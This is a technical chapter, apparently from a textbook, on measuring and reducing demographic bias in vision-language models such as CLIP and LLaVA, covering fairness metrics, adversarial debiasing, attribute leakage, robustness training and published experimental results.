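# Adversarial Training and Judge Models for Fairness in Vision-Language Models

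## Bias in vision-language models and two ways to reduce it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photo collections, describe scenes to people who cannot see them, and answer questions about medical images. When an image shows a person, the output can vary with sensitive attributes, which are properties such as gender, race or age that should not affect the output for the given task. This bias comes at least partly from the training data, which developers collect from the web in quantities too large to check by hand.

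Researchers have proposed many remedies, and this section covers two. The first trains the VLM against an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict the person's group. The second passes the VLM's written reasoning to another model, which checks it for bias. How a VLM turns a photograph into an output determines what each remedy can affect, and there are two main designs.

### From a photograph to an output

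A matching model scores how well an image and a text fit each other. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector u) and another that turns a text into a vector v. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step took a batch of N pairs, computed all N × N similarities, and adjusted the encoders to raise the N scores of true pairs and lower the N² − N scores of mismatched ones. If the texts that accompany photographs of men and of women differ, the scores can pick up the difference, even though nobody tells the model what, for example, a smart person looks like.

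CLIP ranks images by how well they match a text query. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, entered "A photo of a smart person" and ranked faces from FairFace, a set of about 108,000 face images labelled by race, gender and age. The top five faces were heavily skewed towards men. Five images are too few to measure bias, but wider tests point the same way. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested 374 words on four CLIP-based models and found, for example, that "terrorist" retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men. FairFace is balanced by race and gender, so the mix of images does not explain the result. The researchers also found the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train CLIP models.

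A generative VLM writes text in response to an image and a prompt. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides this process into encoding the inputs as vectors, reasoning over the vectors, and decoding the result into an output. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA, an open model that does this with a simple design. CLIP's image encoder converts the picture into a grid of features Z. A learned matrix W then converts these into H = WZ, a sequence of "visual tokens" with the same dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the visual tokens and the user's question, and produces an answer one piece of a word at a time, based on the image, the question and the text so far. Whatever CLIP's encoder records about a person's gender or race is therefore available to the language model, which also has its own associations learned from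 text.

Researchers can test both designs with the same question. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave CLIP two captions, one for a person with wavy hair and one for a person with non-wavy hair, and compared the scores. They asked LLaVA whether the person in the photo had wavy hair, yes or no. Hair is visible in a photo, but generative models have the problem that they also answer questions no photo can settle.

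*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tests eight generative VLMs on 1,505 cropped photographs of faces, using the same questions about hiring, policing and healthcare for each photograph. One question asks for the person's most likely occupation. Another asks, "Does this person likely pose a security threat?" and offers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot tell". "Cannot tell" is the only sound answer, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a threat. On the questions about roles and conditions, the eight models gave unsupported answers, on average, about 28% of the time in the legal domain and about 46% of the time in healthcare.

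*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' judgments of people depend on the face or on the clothes and background in the photograph. The researchers used an image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, changing the apparent race and gender of the face and keeping the scene, pose and clothing fixed. They then showed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earns more, or which one the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to pick the male version for income and the female version for safety. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated photographs, since little besides the face differs. However, the results describe what models do when required to choose,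 and the researchers discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused.

### What "less bias" can mean

A claim that a method makes a VLM less biased can refer to three different changes, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from failing to distinguish them.

Reducing bias can mean reducing the demographic information inside the model, which can be tested by checking whether a classifier can still predict gender or race from the model's internal vectors. Withholding the attribute does not achieve this because, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, other features usually encode it redundantly. A photograph of a face, for example, contains many cues to gender. A model also needs some demographic information to match a picture to the words "a woman riding a bicycle", and it could hold that information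 without using it to decide who looks smart.

Reducing bias can mean making outcomes more equal, so that groups appear equally often at the top of the ranking or receive the label "suspect" equally often. This definition concerns the model's behaviour, regardless of what its internal vectors contain.

Reducing bias can also mean making fewer unsupported claims about people. Equal outcomes do not guarantee this, because a model can make baseless guesses about everyone at the same rate. In tests by Khazaie and colleagues, Llama-3.2-Vision gave a substantive answer to 99.0% of the questions about roles and conditions that could not be answered from the image. That rate differed between groups by only 0.7 percentage points, the smallest gap among the eight models. But this gap measures only how often the model guessed. For harmful answers, the same model had the widest gap of the eight, at 6.2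 points. Qwen3-VL is perhaps a clearer example, because its gap in harmful answers was 1.2 points, yet it made unsupported guesses 31.9% of the time.

### Measuring differences between groups

Most experiments in this field report equality of outcomes using a few standard measures. An invented example shows how these work. A VLM looks at photographs of 100 men and 100 women on a building site and answers whether each person is wearing a helmet. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are wearing one. The table gives the answers of the original model and of a version trained to be fairer.

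| | Helmet, model answers yes | Helmet, model answers no | No helmet, model answers yes | No helmet, model answers no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, men | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Original model, women | 28 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Altered model, men | 39 | 21 | 14 | 26 |
| Altered model, women | 26 | 14 | 21 | 39 |

Demographic parity requires each group to receive a given outcome equally often. If A is the group and Ŷ is the model's answer, this means Pr(Ŷ = yes | A = man) = Pr(Ŷ = yes | A = woman). The original model answers yes for 54 + 4 = 58 of the 100 men and 28 + 12 = 40 of the 100 women, so the demographic parity gap is 18 percentage points.

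Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, takes the true answer, Y, into account. It requires Pr(Ŷ = yes | A, Y) to be the same for both groups, both among people who wear a helmet (the true positive rate) and among people who do not (the false positive rate). The original model's true positive rate is 54/60 = 90% for men and 28/40 = 70% for women. Its false positive rate is 4/40 = 10% for men and 12/60 = 20% for women. The model therefore violates equalized odds, with a gap of 20 percentage points in the true positive rate and 10 in the false positive rate.

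Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group on which a model is least accurate. The original model correctly classifies 54 + 36 = 90 of the men and 28 + 48 = 76 of the women, so its worst-group accuracy is 76%, against an average of 83%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the groups more finely, by attribute and true label together, which in the example makes women with helmets the worst group, at 70%. In that paper, an ordinary image classifier trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

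These measures can conflict. A perfect model would answer yes for 60 men and 40 women. It would satisfy equalized odds exactly, but its demographic parity gap would be 20 points, larger than that of the flawed original. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and because a firm could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. But equalized odds and accuracy require a true answer to compare with, and there isn't one for "a smart person" or for whether a stranger's face belongs to a threat. For such questions, one can only compare how often each group receives an outcome, or ask whether the model should have answered at all.

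A small gap in percentage points can also hide a large ratio. Khazaie and colleagues report that InternVL3 gave harmful answers to healthcare questions for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of nine. That ratio is unreliable because, with 171 Asian faces and a few questions each, 0.1% is only one or two answers.

The altered model answers yes for 53 men and 47 women, which reduces the demographic parity gap from 18 points to 6. Its true positive rate is 65% and its false positive rate is 35% for both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. It is fairer than the original on both measures, but it is right about only 65 men and 65 women, compared with 90 and 76 for the original. Its error rate is higher for both men and women, with and without helmets.

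Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, and it happens in practice. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, applied existing fairness methods to image classifiers and found that the gaps closed because accuracy fell for all groups, especially those for which the classifiers had been most accurate. They attribute this to large neural networks making almost no errors on their training images, which leaves a fairness method hardly any gap to correct during training. The gap that matters appears only on new images. A classifier that answers at random, or always gives the same answer, satisfies equalized odds, so making a model worse is an easy way to improve its fairness score. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justified. In cancer screening, for instance,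 it means missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in another.

As a safeguard, Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting worst-group accuracy, which falls from 76% to 65% in the example and makes the altered model easy to spot. Tan and colleagues use a stricter "no harm" condition, under which no group may have a higher expected error than under ordinary training.

### An adversary and a judge

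In adversarial debiasing, developers train a VLM alongside an adversary, a second model trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the VLM's internal states or outputs. They train the VLM to do its task while making the adversary fail. In the version that Berg and colleagues built for CLIP, the adversary receives only the similarity scores between a face and a set of queries such as "a photo of a good person". If it cannot tell men from women by these scores, the scores no longer contain the gender difference it was using. A model could defeat any adversary by levelling down, giving every image the same score for every query, but it would then be useless for search. To prevent this, Berg and colleagues also restrict which parameters can change and train on ordinary image–caption matching at the same time. "Adversarial training" can also mean robustness training, in which developers train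 a model on inputs altered to cause errors, such as photographs with small changes to the pixels.

A generative VLM gives an answer with a rationale, its stated reasoning, and a judge model scores this text or flags it as biased. Developers can then use the verdict to reject the answer, have it rewritten or train the VLM further. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2025) includes rationales that a judge ought to catch. Five small open models were told to choose an occupation for each of 420 faces from a list that included "Criminal", and one model gave a man's turban as its reason for choosing that label. The prompt told the models to pick a label despite the limited context, so the example doesn't show how often this happens unprompted. Other rationales would be harder to catch. One model gave a smile as its reason for labelling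 a man an engineer, and gave the same reason for labelling a woman a homemaker. Neither rationale mentions gender, so a judge that reads them one at a time would have little reason to flag either one.

Each remedy acts on a proxy for the model's behaviour. The adversary acts on what a classifier can predict, and the judge acts on what the rationale contains. Both therefore need to be tested on whether they reduce bias in the rankings and answers people receive, and on how much they reduce utility, meaning how well the model does its intended task.

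## What adversarial training optimises and what it can guarantee

Adversarial debiasing trains an encoder, a task head and an adversary together. The encoder f turns an image X into a vector Z = f(X). The task head g turns Z into an answer, and the adversary h uses the same Z to predict the person's group A. In the building-site example, g predicts whether someone is wearing a helmet and h predicts whether that person is a man or a woman. In a generative VLM, g would be the whole language model.

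Let T be the task loss, a number that rises as the answers get worse, and S the adversary's loss, which rises as its guesses about the group get worse. The objective is

min over f and g, max over h: average of T(g(Z), Y) − λ · S(h(Z), A)

S enters with a minus sign, so maximising over h makes S small and produces the best adversary available. Minimising over f and g makes T small and S large, producing a model that can do its task using vectors from which that adversary cannot recover the group. The constant λ sets how much task loss the developers will accept to hide the group. At λ = 0, the model trains normally.

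### One training step

Each step needs a batch of images with a task label and a group label for every person, so developers must know or guess the group of everyone in the training data, even if the finished model never receives it. The encoder computes the vectors, the task head answers, and the adversary guesses. The training algorithm first adjusts the adversary's parameters to lower S, leaving the encoder alone. Then it adjusts the task head to lower T and the encoder to lower T − λS. For a single encoder weight w and a learning rate μ, the update is

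w ← w − μ (∂T/∂w − λ ∂S/∂w)

Suppose that w strengthens a feature that helps with both predictions, so that raising w by one unit would lower the task loss by 0.3 and the adversary's loss by 0.5. The bracket is then −0.3 + 0.5λ, which is zero at λ = 0.6. With λ = 0.2 it equals −0.2, so w rises and training strengthens the feature further. With λ = 1 it equals +0.2, so w falls and training weakens the feature, even though it is useful for the task.

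Standard training software minimises a single loss, which makes a min-max problem awkward to run. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z through unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The software can then minimise T + S as a single loss, and each step updates the adversary to lower S and the encoder, which receives the reversed gradient, to raise it.

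Other implementations alternate between the two updates. In principle, the adversary should reach its optimum before each encoder update, but that would take far too long, so in practice it takes one step at a time. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, call this a heuristic and offer no guarantee that it converges. They add that it is delicate because the encoder gets only a weak gradient if the adversary is too good and an uninformative one if it is poor.

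### What the adversary receives

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, before it was used for fairness. They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as book reviews, to work on another, such as reviews of kitchen appliances. Their adversary received the classifier's internal vector and predicted which kind of review it came from. If the adversary could not predict this, the classifier was more likely to work on the new kind of data.

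Edwards and Storkey replaced the product categories with demographic groups. Their adversary also receives the internal vector. To keep the encoder from giving everyone the same vector, their objective includes the error in predicting the task label and, optionally, the error of a decoder that reconstructs the input from the vector. They tested the method on census and hospital records. In a separate experiment, they used an adversary to remove printed names from photographs of faces. They left the harder problem of removing gender from a face for future work.

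In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary only the model's predicted score for demographic parity, and both the score and the true answer Y for equalized odds. Including Y matters when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people for whom the right answer is yes. A perfect prediction then carries some information about the group, but it gives an adversary that already has Y no new information, so the objective doesn't penalise the model for being right. Zhang and colleagues also changed the update rule to subtract the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, because otherwise a step that improves the task can also help the adversary.

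They tested the equalized-odds version on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. After training, the false negative rates were 44.6% for women and 43.5% for men, and the false positive rates were 6.5% and 7.0%. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. However, the published counts show that the equality came partly from levelling down. The share of high-earning men whom the model missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5%, while the share for women hardly changed. Among the 5,421 women in the test set, errors rose from 385 to 576, and the entire increase came from low earners whom the model now classed as high earners. That error could benefit the person concerned in some uses of the prediction, but the model became less accurate for both groups.

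*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) goes back to an adversary that receives the internal vector, and also gives it the true answer when the target is equalized odds. The method, LAFTR, is meant for an organisation that releases vectors to others without knowing how they will use them. It trains an encoder and an adversary together with a classifier, a decoder or both. It then freezes the encoder and discards the rest, and anyone can train an ordinary classifier on the vectors. LAFTR also averages the adversary's errors within each group before adding them up, so that a large group cannot outweigh a small one.

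An adversary's usefulness depends on its input. Madras and colleagues show that an optimal adversary that receives only outputs and labels has the same effect as adding the parity or equalized-odds gap to the loss as a penalty, so developers could use the penalty instead. An adversary that receives the vector is a stronger test because it covers unanticipated uses of the vector. In an experiment with health records, classifiers for ten new tasks had an equalized-odds gap about 20% smaller on average when trained on LAFTR's vectors than on the raw data. An output-only adversary did about as well as a plain fairness penalty.

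Berg and colleagues' adversary for CLIP is closer to the output-only design, because it receives similarity scores for a chosen list of queries. Even if it fails to predict the protected attribute from those scores, an adversary given scores for other queries that a user might type might succeed.

### What a defeated adversary proves

If the two groups are equally large and no classifier can predict the group from Z better than a coin toss, every answer computed from Z satisfies demographic parity. Madras and colleagues prove this by using the task head itself as an adversary. In the helmet example, the original model answers yes for 58 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An adversary that guesses "man" whenever the model answers yes, and "woman" otherwise, is right about 58 men and 60 women, or 59% of the 200 people. That is 9 points above chance, half of the 18-point parity gap. The best possible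 adversary does at least as well, so the parity gap is at most twice the margin by which that adversary beats chance, and if that margin is zero, so is the gap.

The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but the one used in training can be much weaker. Suppose an encoder gives every woman the value 0, half of the men +1 and the other half −1. The average is 0 for both groups, so a logistic regression adversary, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of its inputs, minimises its training loss by outputting 50% for everyone. The encoder therefore gets no signal that the value reveals gender. But squaring the value separates men from women perfectly, so any later classifier flexible enough to do the equivalent of squaring can treat the two groups differently to any degree.

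Edwards and Storkey therefore state their version of the bound only for a set of possible adversaries that includes the task classifier. This condition is easy to meet when the classifier is small. In a generative VLM such as LLaVA, however, the component that reads the image vectors is a language model with billions of parameters, which is far more flexible than an adversary with one or two hidden layers. An adversary that sees only the output avoids this problem when the output is a single yes or no, because there is little for it to miss, but not when the output is a paragraph of text.

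"Chance level" accuracy can also be misleading when the groups differ in size. If 90% of the people in a dataset are men, an adversary that always guesses "man" is right 90% of the time. Suppose the vector shows that some people have a 5% chance of being women and others a 20% chance. The best guess for everyone is still "man", so accuracy stays at 90% even though the vector carries information about gender. Scoring the adversary by the average of its accuracy on men and its accuracy on women, as LAFTR does with its groups, would reveal this information.

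Zhang and colleagues prove that if training converges, their adversary gains nothing from the model's output. The proof assumes a loss that is convex in the adversary's parameters and concave in the model's, which they acknowledge rarely holds for neural networks. In their experiment, which targeted equalized odds, training tended to settle near demographic parity until they increased the weight on the adversary gradually.

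### Leakage after the adversary has failed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether beating the adversary during training is enough to remove a sensitive attribute. The tasks included predicting whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the tweet author's race (estimated from location and wording), gender and age. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and trained each encoder with gradient reversal until the adversary's accuracy hovered around 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained an "attacker", a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the encoder's vectors.

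| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, after debiasing | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Debiasing removed more than half of the attacker's lead over chance on race in the emoji task, but very little of its lead on gender or age. Used as a classifier, the attacker that reached 63.1% accuracy has a parity gap of 26 points, so decisions based on these "debiased" vectors could differ by that much between the two groups. The mention classifier itself may or may not have such a gap, because leakage doesn't measure it.

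Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. In the emoji task, using five adversaries at once cut the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, or with λ raised to 5, the model could no longer learn the task. Larger adversaries helped for some attributes and not for others. Elazar and Goldberg also built a more realistic dataset in which race and sentiment went together 80% of the time. On that dataset, the standard adversary cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%. Every larger adversary they tried left more leakage, with attacker accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

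It is unclear why a new classifier can recover attributes that an identical adversary could not. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the encoder had overfitted, cleaning its training examples without learning to clean new ones, because attackers also recovered the attributes from the training examples. The adversary may lag behind an encoder that keeps changing, whereas the attacker has a fixed target. But giving the adversary a head start or restarting it from time to time did not help, so lag may be only part of the explanation. Rare words do seem to play a role. The tweets that attackers repeatedly classified correctly contained less common words, which had probably received too few updates for the encoder to neutralise them.

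Madras and colleagues ran a smaller check of the same kind on their health records, where always guessing the larger age group is right about 74% of the time. A new classifier reached 78.7% on vectors from ordinary training and 76.1% on vectors from LAFTR, so a little under half of its lead over guessing remained. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) repeats the warning that an encoder trained against a weak adversary may not hold up against a strong one, and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. All of these tests used text or tables, and it may well be harder to remove the information from a face image than from a tweet. At a minimum, an adversary's score from training should not count as evidence that the information is gone. Showing that requires testing with new attackers, preferably of several kinds, on people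 who were not in the training data.

Even with balanced data, a representation with no leakage guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it guarantees both. Suppose that half of each group should get a yes, and that a model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% for men, but rates of 60% and 40% for women. It answers yes for half of the men and half of the women, so its answer carries no information about gender, but it is far less accurate for women. To rule this out, the adversary must also receive the true answer, as in the versions by Zhang and colleagues and by Madras and colleagues.

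### What parity costs in accuracy

If an adversary did enforce exact parity, there would be a limit on how accurate the model could be. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the error rates of the two groups then add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |base rate in group 0 − base rate in group 1|

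Suppose the correct answer is yes for 30% of one group and 50% of the other. Under demographic parity, the model answers yes for the same share of both groups. Its error rate in each group is at least the difference between that share and the share for whom yes is correct. If it answers yes for 40% of each group, at least 10% of the first group get a wrong yes and at least 10% of the second get a wrong no. If it answers yes for 30%, it can be right about everyone in the first group but must be wrong about at least 20% of the second. Whatever the share, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This holds for any model that satisfies parity, however it was trained.

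Unlike overall accuracy, the sum counts both groups equally, whatever their size. Suppose 90% of people belong to the group with the 50% base rate. A model that answers yes for half of each group could be right about everyone in the majority and wrong about 20% of the minority, and its overall error rate would be only 2%.

If parity is only approximate, the minimum total error falls by the size of the remaining gap. In the same example, a model that keeps a gap of 5 points must have a total error of at least 15 points. Most of the damage in the helmet example was avoidable by this measure. The base rates there are 60% and 40%, and the altered model keeps a gap of 6 points, so its two error rates had to add up to at least 14 points, but they add up to 70.

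Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on the Adult data with increasing weight on an adversary. The base rates in that dataset are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
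| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Raising the weight to 5 cut the parity gap by almost 16 points and increased overall error by 0.9. Going from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4. Zhao and Gordon present the results as confirming their theory, and error does rise as the gap falls, but the bound explains little of what the table shows. At a weight of 5 it requires a total error of at least 16.5 points, and the network was already at 27.5 before any debiasing, because census records do not predict income very well. The bound constrains models that would otherwise be nearly perfect, but for a mediocre model the developers' choice of weight matters more.

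Their theory also shows that vectors that look alike across groups bring the groups' error rates closer together if the same decision rule is about right for both groups and the labels contain little noise. This effect was small in the Adult test, where the difference between the two error rates fell from 11.5 points to 10.6, then rose to 11.2 with the largest weight.

The bound does not require any error when base rates are equal, because the minimum is then zero and a perfect model satisfies parity. It also does not require error when the target is equalized odds, which a perfect model satisfies whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires only equal error rates. Enforcing equalized odds or accuracy parity still reduces an imperfect model's performance, as Zhang and colleagues' result shows,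 but the bound does not make that loss necessary.

The bound also does not apply to a query such as "a smart person", which has no true answer and therefore no base rate. The theorem implies no loss from making CLIP rank men and women equally for that query. Other searches can still become less useful, and finding out whether they do requires an experiment.

The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where they are wrong. In medical images, for example, annotators may outline skin lesions more loosely for some skin tones than for others. If such mistakes cause a difference in base rates, part of the "error" that parity forces on a model is disagreement with bad labels, which may be an improvement.

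### Robustness training and its uneven effects

Robustness training also has a min-max objective, which is probably why the two methods share a name. For a model with parameters θ, it is

min over θ: average of [max over δ, with no pixel changed by more than ε, of L(θ; X + δ, Y)]

The inner step searches for a small change δ to the image that makes the model's loss L as large as possible. The outer step then trains the model to give the right answer on the changed image. The formula includes no second classifier and no sensitive attribute, so it does not train the model to treat groups alike.

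Adversarial training for robustness can make a model's accuracy less even across categories. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cars and cats. After ordinary training, the error rate in each category was about 7%, give or take 5 points, and an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels fooled the model every time. Adversarial training lowered the average error under attack to 56.4%, but the rate was 34.3% for cars and 82.4% for cats. On unaltered pictures, the adversarially trained model's error rate was 6.1% for cars and 32.8% for cats. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss these gaps.

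In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz and colleagues (2020) found gaps between categories across different datasets, architectures and training schedules, and robustness training seemed to widen them. They attribute the gaps partly to the model confusing categories that look alike. Giving the weak categories more weight in training narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

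Researchers have since proposed many refinements. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists methods that penalise uneven error rates, vary attack strength by category, or concentrate on the worst category. These methods have not eliminated the problem. *FERD* (2025) still calls large differences between categories an inevitable result of making a model more robust, and *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure the differences in a finished model.

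"Fairness" in these titles means equal accuracy across object categories, not across demographic groups. The results are a good reason to check a robust VLM's accuracy by gender, race and age, since adversarial training could affect faces that the model already confuses in the same way it affected cats, but they are not evidence that this happens.

Robustness training does not always make even generative VLMs' robustness better. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applied it to LLaVA, with L as the loss over the words of the correct answer. With the standard CLIP encoder, the model got worse on both clean and altered images. It improved only when training started from an image encoder that was already robust.

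## Experiments on models that match images with text

Berg and colleagues applied adversarial debiasing to CLIP in 2022, and researchers still use their measures to test new methods. They froze the whole model and trained only a short addition to the user's query, because OpenAI had not released the data needed to retrain CLIP and the computing would have cost too much.

### Two learned tokens and an adversary

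CLIP's text encoder first converts each piece of a query into a vector, called a token embedding. Berg and colleagues inserted two extra embeddings before the first word. These do not represent words, so training can set them to whatever values best serve the objective. The two embeddings contain a few thousand adjustable numbers at most, compared with over 100 million in the full model, so training them cannot easily destroy what CLIP has learned.

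The training data were gender-labeled FairFace photographs and ten queries of the form "A photo of a smart person", with adjectives in opposite pairs such as "good" and "evil". CLIP scored each photograph against all ten queries. The adversary, a small network with two hidden layers, predicted the person's gender from these ten scores alone. It trained by itself for two passes through the data, and then training alternated between the adversary and the tokens, with ten batches for each. The tests added other phrasings and adjectives, such as "lazy" and "trustworthy".

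The published formula for the total loss is S + λC, where S is the adversary's loss and C is CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss for matching images with captions. Tokens that minimised this sum would help the adversary. But Berg and colleagues write that the tokens should maximise S, so the objective must be

min over the tokens: λC − S, while the adversary minimises S

Here λ is the weight on the ordinary task, so a larger λ means less debiasing. Berg and colleagues mostly used 0.05. In the general objective for adversarial debiasing, λ is instead the weight on the adversary.

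### Measuring skew in a ranking

Berg and colleagues first tried a measure adapted from psychology's implicit association test, but small changes in the wording of a query could reverse its sign. They settled on two measures from research on search rankings.

For each group, MaxSkew@k divides the group's share of the first k results by its desired share and takes the natural logarithm. The score is the largest of these values. Suppose a query returns four faces in the order man, man, man, woman, and half should be women. The skew is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 for men and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69 for women, so MaxSkew@4 is 0.41. The score would be the same if the woman came first, because order within the first k results does not affect it.

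NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence) does depend on the order. At each position i, it compares the mix of groups in the first i results, Dᵢ, with the desired mix D:

NDKL = (1/Z) · Σ KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) / log₂(i + 1)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of (actual share) × ln(actual share / desired share) over the groups. Dividing each divergence by log₂(i + 1) gives early positions more weight, and Z is the sum of the weights. For man, man, man, woman, the four divergences are 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.13, and NDKL is 0.60. With the woman first, they are 0.69, 0, 0.06 and 0.13, and NDKL is 0.30. Strict alternation would still give 0.28 on a list this short, because the first result alone cannot be half of each group. Neither measure shows which group the ranking favours.

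Later papers use similar names for different quantities. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, define "max skew" using the relative difference between groups' average similarity scores, so their figures are not comparable with Berg and colleagues'. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the absolute value of the logarithm, so a group's near-absence from the results counts as much as another group's dominance.

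### What the adversary achieved

The table gives gender skew in the first 1,000 FairFace results for each query. It also gives retrieval on Flickr photographs, which is how often the right image is among the first five results for its caption. The table includes CLIP-clip, an earlier method that deletes the dimensions of CLIP's vectors with the most information about gender.

| Version | MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL | Flickr retrieval |
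|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.233 | 0.104 | 85.9% |
| Tokens, adversary only | 0.073 | 0.021 | 64.2% |
| Tokens, contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 0.104 | 90.6% |
| Tokens, both | 0.113 | 0.036 | 88.5% |
| CLIP-clip, few dimensions deleted | 0.122 | 0.038 | 82.6% |
| CLIP-clip, more dimensions deleted | 0.073 | 0.023 | 78.5% |

The adversary alone cut MaxSkew by 69% and NDKL by 80%, but retrieval performance fell by 25%. With the contrastive loss added, MaxSkew fell by 52% and NDKL by 65%. Retrieval was then 3% better than the original CLIP's, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, was about 1% worse. If half of the results should show each gender, the original CLIP's MaxSkew of 0.233 means that about 63% show the favoured gender. Using the adversary and the contrastive loss together lowers that to about 56%.

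The 3% improvement in retrieval is weak evidence about the effect of debiasing. Berg and colleagues computed the contrastive loss on the training split of a Flickr collection and measured retrieval on its test split. Training with that loss alone raised retrieval to 90.6%, so adding the adversary lowered it by about 2 points. CLIP-clip had no such training on Flickr photographs. On ImageNet, where neither method had this advantage, the mild version of CLIP-clip also lost about 1%, and its MaxSkew was only slightly higher than that of the combined version.

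Much of the drop in retrieval in the adversary-only version probably came from the added tokens. Adding two untrained tokens, before any debiasing, cut retrieval from 85.9% to 70.1%, nearly three-quarters of the total drop. Even so, CLIP-clip reached the same MaxSkew of 0.073 with 78.5% retrieval and no adversary, so the contrastive loss seems essential to the case for Berg and colleagues' method.

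Training larger parts of CLIP against the adversary, without the contrastive loss, made the bias far worse. MaxSkew rose to 0.642 when Berg and colleagues trained the final projection layers, 0.691 when they trained layers of the text encoder, and 0.688 with what they call full fine-tuning. With two groups and an even target, the highest possible value is ln 2, or 0.693, so for most queries nearly all of the first 1,000 results must have shown the same gender. Berg and colleagues do not explain this, but the objective may be responsible, because an adversary's loss is highest when it is confidently wrong. A model can make the adversary confidently wrong by exaggerating the difference between men and women in the opposite direction to the one the adversary has learned, and a model with more adjustable parameters can do so more easily.

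### Other faces and other attributes

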